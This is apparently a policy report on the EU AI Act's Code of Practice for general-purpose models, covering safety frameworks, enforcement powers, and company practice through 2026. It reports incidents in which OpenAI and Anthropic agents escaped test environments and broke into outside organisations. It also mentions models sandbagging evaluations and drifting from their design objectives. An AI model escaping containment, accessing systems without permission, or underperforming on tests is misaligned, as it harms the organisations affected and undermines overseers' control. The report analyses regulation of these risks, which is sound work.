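Soder and Prović see the Code more as a way to "formalise and add legal weight" to norms that were already emerging than as an attempt to export new rules. Companies had promised in Seoul in 2024 to test models before release, and the G7 countries had agreed a similar code of conduct. Those commitments include a risk-management process, while the EU's Code lists the risks to test for and sets deadlines for the paperwork. This reading supports the view that the Code matters most when a company wants to go back on a promise, and its value then depends on enforcement.

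### One model, from notification to release

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code decides on 1 February 2027 to train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and plans to release it in Europe on 1 September.

**Notification.** The Act itself requires this step. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Our developer knows the size of the run in advance, so its deadline is 15 February, probably long before training ends. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides. If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk once it finds out. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

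**The safety framework.** The remaining steps follow the Code, whose full text is in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The developer must approve a framework within four weeks of notifying, here by 15 March, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework sets out when the developer will test the model during training, which capability levels require stronger protection, and what that protection will be. It also states when the developer expects to build a model that exceeds the highest capability level any of its models has reached so far. This gives regulators early warning of new capabilities, though its reliability depends on the developer's forecasts.

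The framework must also name who is responsible for risk. The Code divides the work into four roles: managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, overseeing it from the board, and giving the board independent assurance that it is adequate. A large developer can meet the requirement by giving the monitoring role to a senior executive who does not also run research or products, so that the person who assesses a launch is not the one who gains from it. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis with a checklist, because it was unclear how to apply this.

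Protection for whistleblowers is weaker. Soder and Prović note that earlier drafts of the Code had provisions on whistleblowers, while the final text refers to an EU directive that probably does not cover staff in the United States. The Code mentions a policy of not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities, but only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The drafters saw a gap and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for such reports.

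**Identifying the risks.** Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its model is for:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
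- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has more discretion over these, because it decides which of them its model poses. For each risk on the final list, it writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen.

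Next, the developer analyses each harm, estimating how likely and how severe it is. It collects outside information, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model. The testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, which may mean giving it extra tools or retraining it to stop refusing requests. They must also guard against the model recognising a test and deliberately performing badly. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Because the final estimate can be either a probability or a label such as "moderate", estimates from different companies are hard to compare.

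A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin for errors in its tests and protections.

This freedom can lead two companies to opposite decisions about the same model, even if both follow the procedure. For example, a novice in a test might complete 40% of a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help. Company A starts its tier at 50% with a margin of 15 percentage points, so it acts from 35% and must add protections before release. Company B starts its tier at 70% with a margin of 10 points, so it acts only from 60% and can release the model with its existing protections.

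| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 40% | 40% |
| Start of the tier | 50% | 70% |
| Safety margin | 15 points | 10 points |
| Company must act from | 35% | 60% |
| Result | More protection before release | Release as planned |

The Code limits this freedom somewhat. Company B must justify its tier in writing, and the AI Office, which can read both frameworks, can ask why B tolerates more risk. If B changes a tier shortly before a launch, it must record how and why and send the AI Office the updated framework. These rules let the regulator see a lenient threshold, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum acceptable level of risk.

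Competition makes the thresholds especially hard to maintain. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where a developer may want to advance its models because a rival has deployed potentially unsafe ones. The Code has no specific rule on these clauses. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office insisted that companies use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office's position shows how it reads the Code, but leaves open what counts as exceptional when rivals release new models all the time.

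**Safety measures.** If the risks are too high, the developer adds protections and repeats the assessment. Examples in the Code include removing dangerous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its answers and limiting access to vetted users. The developer chooses which measures to use, but they must withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. A filter that stops ordinary users but fails against a well-known trick would not be enough.

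**Security.** The developer must also prevent theft of the model's parameters, since a thief could run a copy without any filters. It must plan at least for dishonest insiders and for a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must defend against a foreign intelligence service, which has far more resources, only if it expects such an attacker. The Code lists concrete measures, including a register of every copy, encryption, background checks and isolated computing environments that prevent a model from copying itself out. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

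A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing it. But whenever a company releases a strong model for download, other companies no longer have to meet the commitment for any models weaker than that one.

**Outside evaluation.** In addition to its own testing, the developer must have independent evaluators test the model. This is not required if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer searches early and still finds nobody qualified, for instance after a public call of 20 business days. For a September launch, a search of that length followed by 20 business days of testing has to begin by 7 July.

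Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could become common. A developer that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the developer also decides how large that allowance is.

Under the exception for similar models, a model released before the Code's publication can serve as the safe point of comparison even if it never went through the Code's process, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This is of little use to a company at the frontier, because the new model's scores on relevant tests must be no higher than the old one's, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.

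By the day of release, the AI Office must have a model report that explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report describes the tests and their results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These examples let officials check, for instance, whether the model failed a task or refused to try it. The report also includes any outside evaluators' findings and outlines how the developer plans to change the model over the next six months.

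A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, in this case on 22 September. The AI Office does not approve models in advance, so even a report delivered on time arrives too late for a long review before launch. Europeans could use the model for three weeks before officials see the full test results.

The timetable also means that a developer could use a new model internally for months after only light testing. The Code requires a full assessment before release, but during training it allows lighter, often automated tests unless something suggests that more is needed. Developers commit to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and this commitment covers internal use, but they could judge that risk from the lighter tests alone.

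### After release

The developer must keep watching for misuse and new abilities. It must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. While the model is still among its most capable, the developer must send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one is less than a month away.

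Now suppose that in November 2027 the developer learns that attackers used the model to break into a water company. The Code sets the deadline for its first report by the kind of harm:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
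| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer has five days to file its first report if the attackers only got into the network, or two if they permanently disabled the water supply. This report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. An analysis of the cause can follow in updates, which are due every four weeks until the developer has dealt with the incident. A final report is due within 60 days after that.

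The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, so a company that monitors poorly may learn of an incident late and still meet the deadline. To counter this, the Code requires signatories to search police reports, news and social media, and to tell users where they can report problems. A near miss does not trigger an incident report by itself, though it may oblige the developer to reassess the model and update its report.

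### What the public can see

Most of the information these duties produce goes to the regulator. The table separates the Act's requirements from the detail the Code adds.

| Item | Binding on every covered developer? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Yes | The public |
| Technical documentation | Yes, with an open-source exemption below the systemic-risk level | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model get a separate set |
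| Notification of a model with systemic risk | Yes | The Commission, which must publish a list of models |
| Evaluation, risk reduction and cybersecurity | Yes in general terms; the Code supplies the methods | The AI Office |
| Safety framework | Only through the Code | The AI Office in full; the public may get a summary |
| Model report | Only through the Code | The AI Office, with cuts only for national security; the public may get a summary |
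| Incident reports | Yes; the Code supplies the deadlines | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and each developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary. Signatories may remove commercially sensitive material and details that would help attackers. Some secrecy is justified because a full account of how a model fails could help someone misuse it.

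If the summaries omit the numbers, researchers and foreign regulators cannot compare one company's threshold with another's. The drafters urged the AI Office to use its "unique insights" in talks with other governments, while respecting trade secrets. What officials choose to share will therefore partly determine whether European reporting improves safety practice elsewhere.

### A year of duties without penalties

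In the year before its enforcement powers began, the Commission relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials discuss a developer's practices with the company and suggest improvements. The AI Office also received information from developers that year and built up the staff and procedures needed for enforcement, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission still prefers these dialogues and planned to continue or intensify them after August 2026, using its formal powers only when the dialogues are not enough.

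The Commission's account doesn't identify any company or any practice that a developer changed, so it shows that the regulator and industry were in contact but provides little evidence about safety. An informal period like this still has practical value, because officials who have never read a model report need to learn what a good one looks like, and companies are more likely to admit a weakness when the admission cannot immediately lead to a fine. It also lets a reluctant developer put off expensive changes for a year. The purely informal period ended on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

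In early February 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, to help companies apply the Code consistently, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). At the fourth meeting, in July, where marginal-risk clauses came up, the AI Office also explained how data on how people use a model after release can correct conclusions drawn from pre-release tests. CADE adds that the office went through what developers must disclose about the software that collects their training data. Such meetings can settle open questions about the Code without a formal amendment, but only signatories take part.

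### Who stayed on the list of signatories

The first published list of the Code's signatories, on 1 August 2025, had some 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By early February 2026 the Code had 29 signatories. That matches an earlier version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which listed 28 companies plus Elon Musk's xAI, listed separately because it signed only the safety chapter. On 1 August 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies and xAI, and the list was the same in September.

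Eight names had gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None is a known developer of frontier models. One name, AI Studio Delta, was new. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI remained.

The Commission's list does not include reasons for the departures, and the eight companies may not all have withdrawn. The Commission names only signatories that agree to appear, so a company could disappear from the list and still be bound by its signature. Most likely, the Code was of little use to them. The Commission let companies sign if they might become providers of general-purpose models in the future, but a small firm that never trained such a model has no duties under Articles 53 or 55 for the Code to simplify. By remaining a signatory, it would keep a public commitment without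 any legal benefit when enforcement was about to begin.

Fear of enforcement is a weaker explanation. The timing is consistent with it, since the eight left the list before the Commission's powers took effect, but a company with a covered model would keep all its duties after leaving and would attract more questions. Large developers have a motive to stay for the same reason. The Act covers their models whether or not they sign, so by leaving they would lose the simpler route to compliance without shedding any legal duties. A shorter list is therefore poor evidence that the EU's retreat weakened commitment to frontier safety.

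The companies that never signed matter more. Meta announced that it would not sign even before the first list of signatories appeared, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are on neither version of the list. If any of these companies offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, the AI Office has to judge its alternative measures case by case, with no agreed framework, tiers or report format. The same applies to xAI's measures on transparency and copyright, but xAI has accepted the Code's procedure for severe risks.

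## How the EU has used its enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to make model developers answer questions, open their models to testing, change how they work, or pay a fine. By early December it was known to have used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information. It sent some requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations of the two companies, although lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing.

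### The powers, from mildest to most severe

**Requests for information.** The AI Office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports from any developer of a general-purpose model. A developer that ignores a request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine. Christoph considers the office's other powers dependent on this one, because the office cannot judge a company's safety work without reliable information.

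**Access to the model.** If the documents are not enough, or the Commission's independent experts raise an alert, the office can test the model or appoint outsiders to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the practical terms, and has been in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators may ask for the model's parameters and source code, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have, which may include versions without the filters applied for customers.

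The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so a developer cannot meet the requirement with a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. It can also require the developer to turn off any logging of what the evaluators do, because a company that could read the test questions could train its model to pass the tests.

**Required changes.** When the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce the risk. It may first open a structured dialogue. If the company then offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action, much as it does in competition cases. This could improve safety more than a fine would, because a commitment can specify a practice, such as running dangerous tests on computers that cannot reach the internet.

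In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the evidence suggests at first sight that there has been a breach, the Commission can issue an interim order to keep the model off the market even before opening proceedings. These powers work best for models that run on their developer's own computers, because no order can retrieve parameters that people have already downloaded, such as those of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July.

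The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would exceed €9 billion. The percentage is lower than under the GDPR (4%) or the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (6%). But the Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas GDPR enforcement depends on 27 national systems, some of which are short of staff.

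Before it can fine a company for a breach, the Commission has to open proceedings, set out preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond. It has five years to impose the fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from when it ended. News reports of a "formal investigation" refer to the opening of such proceedings. The Commission can request documents, test models and require changes without opening proceedings, so it may be active even when there is no formal investigation.

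### Who does the work

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts the safety team at 36. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the team had more than 40 people. Virkkunen added that most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

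The Code's drafters expected the extra duties for models with systemic risk to apply to 5 to 15 companies. If 38 people were divided evenly among them, two to eight would have to read each company's safety framework and model reports, follow up on its incidents and check its tests. A developer may have hundreds of people working on one model. The Omnibus has added to the AI Office's workload by also putting it in charge of many AI systems, including developers' own chatbots.

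In May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources were not keeping pace with its tasks. The Commission has since proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two teams have 71 people and should gain about 40 more during 2027, for a total of roughly 110. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

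Outside experts make up for some of this. On 1 June the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most members work in academia. According to the Commission, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast of the Act's influence abroad.

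The panel can vote by simple majority to issue a "qualified alert" about a model, which allows the Commission to demand information, run an evaluation and require changes, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. An alert can also lead the Commission to class the model as one with systemic risk. The Commission decides how to respond to an alert.

The Commission can appoint panel members directly as evaluators, but it must first consider any contracts they have had with the developer being evaluated, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but much of the experience of testing frontier models comes from work for the companies that build them, so the rule may shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

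### The episode over Mythos

At the end of July 2026, The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had, though, offered ENISA access to Mythos. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency and supports the Commission. The Commission promised a blueprint for structured access as part of a plan on AI and cybersecurity.

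At that time the Commission could ask for access to the model but could not require it. Anthropic had duties under the Act, but it could decide which European body would see the model, when, and on what terms. Virkkunen told Parliament that this would change in August, when companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models.

The delay in this episode mostly reflects the old arrangement, under which the office had no power to compel access. Since August a refusal can lead to a fine, but the office still faces three practical limits. It has to know that a model exists and is worth testing. It needs people and computers to test it with, and the EU evaluation capacity that the European Commission announced in July will not be operational until 2027. It can compel access only to models that the Act covers. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*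 (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview. The legal dispute over the summer's incidents also covers whether the Commission can demand to test a model that its developer has not released in Europe.

### From the July incidents to the December reports

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained about the OpenAI case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

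OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, though it is unclear whether it had to. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required the report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, written with Hannes Bastians, Herbosch (2026), a member of the Scientific Panel, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. If Hennis is right, OpenAI reported voluntarily, and a less open company could lawfully have kept quiet.

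When enforcement began in August, the European Commission opened a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers and another for companies that build on other providers' models (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The whistleblower tool is the dedicated channel that the Code's drafters had requested.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests the same month, but accounts of them differ. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) describes two sets of requests, one on security and safety for selected developers of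 the most advanced models, and one on copyright for more than 30 companies. Nemko Digital's account is more plausible, because most of the 30-plus companies would have no systemic-risk duties to answer questions about.

The questions to the leading developers covered three subjects:

- **Security:** how the developer stops people, or other AI systems, from stealing the model, and how it protects the buildings and machines. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, this included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
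- **Outside evaluation:** what access independent evaluators get, and what the developer does with their recommendations.
- **Monitoring:** how the developer watches the use of a model after release.

Outsiders can rarely see these practices. A developer may promise independent testing in its published framework without disclosing that the testers had two weeks and no access to the unfiltered model. The Commission has not named the recipients of its requests. Virkkunen said that some developers got no request because the office had already been in close dialogue with them, so a company that received none has not necessarily satisfied the regulator.

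On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The experts warned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. They also worried that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. The Commission's page on the panel records the meeting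 but no qualified alert.

The requests about the summer's incidents became public five days later. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Bot Mutiny adds that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

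Borak's report also mentions hacking incidents involving models from Meta, which never signed the Code. The Commission had warned developers outside the Code to expect more questions than signatories, but the two companies named in press reports are both signatories. The list of recipients is secret, so Meta may have been questioned too, and outsiders can't check whether the Commission is acting on its warning.

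On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the two companies requests and was assessing their replies.

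### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The narrow reading, that the Act does not cover models before their release, is based on its text. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu sees a gap here, because the duties to document, evaluate, report and secure a model apply only after its release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

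The Act's research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to leave the laboratory.

On this reading, the duties tied to a model's release in Europe would still apply. But the AI Office would have no say over how a developer contains a model in the months before release, and a company could keep its most dangerous model outside the Act by using it only internally. This fits awkwardly with a law that lists loss of control among the risks it addresses, and with the duty to notify the Commission of a large training run, which often falls due long before there is a product to sell. A defender of the narrow reading can answer that the notification duty binds only developers who intend to release the model.

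The Commission has taken a middle position. It "won't enforce in the testing phase", an official told Euronews, but it considers the Act enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The OpenAI case would qualify because Hugging Face operates worldwide and the incident affected customers in the EU. Anthropic's case would depend on where the three organisations do business, which probably explains why the October requests included a question about it.

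The virus comparison makes sense as policy, but the legal text supports it less well. The Act applies when a developer supplies a model, and nobody has supplied an agent that breaks out. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting the agent into service. Even if a court accepted the Commission's view, the office could act only after an escape, and only if the damage reached Europe. The risk of a fine would give developers a reason to improve containment, but officials could not inspect it beforehand.

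People familiar with the planned investigations described to Bloomberg a broader theory that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this theory some support, because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in Europe, so they are providers under the Act whether or not they release a particular test version. Andrš (2026) likewise argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act.

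If the broader theory holds, the AI Office could ask a developer how it isolates its tests before anything has gone wrong, and treat a careless answer as a possible breach. Most of the safety benefit would come from this early questioning, because a model may be at its most dangerous before testing is finished. But the duty applies to each model separately, and a company's other products do not obviously bring its unreleased model within the Act. Taken far enough, the theory would leave little of the exemption that legislators wrote to protect research. A court might accept the theory for a model that the developer later released, because the earlier risk assessment is then part of that model's file, but reject it for a model that never left the company.

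The facts of the OpenAI case could make some of this argument unnecessary. The Next Web reported that two models took part and that one was Sol, then the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, an exemption for research before release cannot easily cover it. But Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report, in which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The legal outcome may therefore depend on which model did what, and the AI Office can establish that only from OpenAI's records.

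Timing may give the companies another defence. The incidents happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching duties that already applied. A company could argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case against a failure that continued into the autumn, such as weak containment left unfixed, or against a misleading answer to one of its requests.

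### Results so far

The table gives the public state of each step on 6 December 2026, four months after the powers took effect.

| Step | State |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | Sent to selected frontier developers, to more than 30 companies, and to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| Answers and documents | Received from OpenAI and Anthropic; the Commission is assessing the replies |
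| Compulsory access to a model | No public decision |
| Required changes or binding commitments | None made public |
| Restriction or recall | None made public |
| Formal proceedings | In preparation, according to Bloomberg's sources; none opened |
| Fines on model developers | None made public |
| More staff | Proposed, subject to the 2027 budget |
| EU evaluation capacity | Announced for 2027 |

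The enforcement powers have most clearly helped the office get information. It could reject the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic as not detailed enough and get further replies under threat of a fine, which it could not have done in July. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows whether the new answers are better. The Commission's December statement mentions requests and replies but no change in either company's practice.

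Four months is early by the standard of the Digital Services Act. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, and that none led to a fine in the first year. Christoph still thinks that platforms took their duties more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The AI Office has matched that pace in its requests with a smaller staff, but it has published no findings.

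Researchers and campaign groups wanted the Commission to act quickly. In a July letter, they urged it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Around the same time, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The fine shows that the Commission will penalise an American company despite such pressure, but it may not do so under the AI Act. That law is untested, and the most likely targets make models that European firms rely on.

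The requests may also have had effects that never became public. A developer that has to state in writing whether its models can break out of their test environments has good reason to check first, because a misleading reply is itself punishable. If it finds a weakness, the company can fix it and report on the repaired version, and neither the public nor a foreign regulator would learn that the EU's request prompted the fix.

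## How AI companies changed their practice

AI developers' published documents mostly suggest that the EU's retreat did not weaken safety practice, since companies kept adopting EU-style measures after the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Anthropic, Google and Meta issued fuller safety frameworks between December 2025 and April 2026, with some wording close to the Code's. But by June 2026 these three companies and OpenAI had also weakened their voluntary promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

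### Why companies signed or refused

The large developers announced their positions on the Code in July 2025, four months before the Omnibus proposal. Anthropic said the Code advanced the transparency, safety and accountability it had long supported. OpenAI tied its signature to plans to expand in Europe, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with companies. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

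Google and xAI shared some of Meta's complaints, so signing the Code is a poor guide to whether a company supports EU regulation. Early that month, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause the Act for two years, including the duties on general-purpose models. Mistral still signed the Code within days. The EU later agreed to a delay, but only for the high-risk duties.

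Signatories have also resisted safety laws elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, describes Anthropic's engagement on policy as generally positive and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as more hostile. OpenAI opposed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and reversed its position on an Illinois bill within a month. The index's reviewers found Mistral the most dismissive of frontier risk.

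These positions make sense if companies signed mainly to simplify their dealings with the regulator. A company that dislikes the law and lobbies to delay it can still have that reason to sign, even after the EU softened its other rules.

### What the safety frameworks took from the Code

Safety frameworks predate the Code. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and companies that joined the Seoul commitments of 2024 promised to set thresholds for severe risk. The existence of a framework is therefore weak evidence of EU influence, though its wording can be better evidence.

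Anthropic now has two frameworks. It uses the newer one, the Frontier Compliance Framework published in December 2025, to comply with California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It keeps the other, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. The compliance framework's definition of systemic risk combines elements of EU and California law. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term, and the reference to the most advanced models at any given time also follows EU usage. The examples of harm, more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage, match the figures in SB 53.

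Other parts of the document follow the Code closely. Anthropic sorts each systemic risk into tiers and builds in "appropriate safety margins", as the Code specifies. Its incident policy has separate categories for a "serious" incident, the EU's term, and a "critical safety incident", California's term. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the framework presents this policy as a way to comply with the Act, the Code and SB 53.

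The compliance framework's coverage of harmful manipulation is the clearest sign of EU influence. The framework covers all four risks named in the Code, while the voluntary policy has no threshold for manipulation. The Code's list is the most likely reason the framework includes manipulation, since California's definition of catastrophic risk counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage, which fits mass manipulation poorly.

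When Anthropic announced the compliance framework in December, it cited SB 53 as the reason, did not mention the EU, and listed only the other three risks. Anthropic either added manipulation later or left it out of the announcement. The company still describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, so it has committed in writing to covering this risk before settling on a way to test for it.

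Google's April 2026 framework has an exploratory threshold for manipulation. Google states that it has defined responsibility for risk "across all levels of the organization", and the Code has a similar provision. The framework also uses the term "post-market monitoring", which comes from EU product law. But it does not name a person or body that can stop a release, and leaves that decision to "the appropriate governance function".

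The Code's influence on Meta is harder to judge because Meta rejected it. Meta's April 2026 framework promises the executive in charge of risk enough "human, financial, and computational resources", the same three kinds that the Code lists. This could be a coincidence, since the words are ordinary, or Meta could be preparing for the AI Office, which expects companies outside the Code to compare their own measures with it. California's influence is easier to see, because Meta lets staff report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, a long phrase that also appears in SB 53. Meta's framework covers three of the Code's four risks and omits manipulation.

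OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, three months before the final Code, so it is not evidence of what the company changed in response. xAI published its framework on 20 August 2025, about three weeks after it agreed to sign the safety chapter. The xAI framework assigns owners to individual risks but does not specify who decides on a release. It also has no oversight body or audit, although the Code calls for oversight and independent assurance.

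The table compares the public frameworks as they stood on 3 June 2026.

| Company | Position on the Code | Latest framework | Severe harm, as the company defines it | Who approves a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Compliance framework, March 2026; voluntary policy, April 2026 | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage (compliance framework) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
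| OpenAI | Signed | April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Company leadership; a board committee can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | April 2026 | No figure | Not named |
| Meta | Refused | April 2026 | A list of outcomes for each risk, without a common figure | Chief AI Officer |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from malicious use | Not named |
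| Mistral | Signed | None published | None published | None published |

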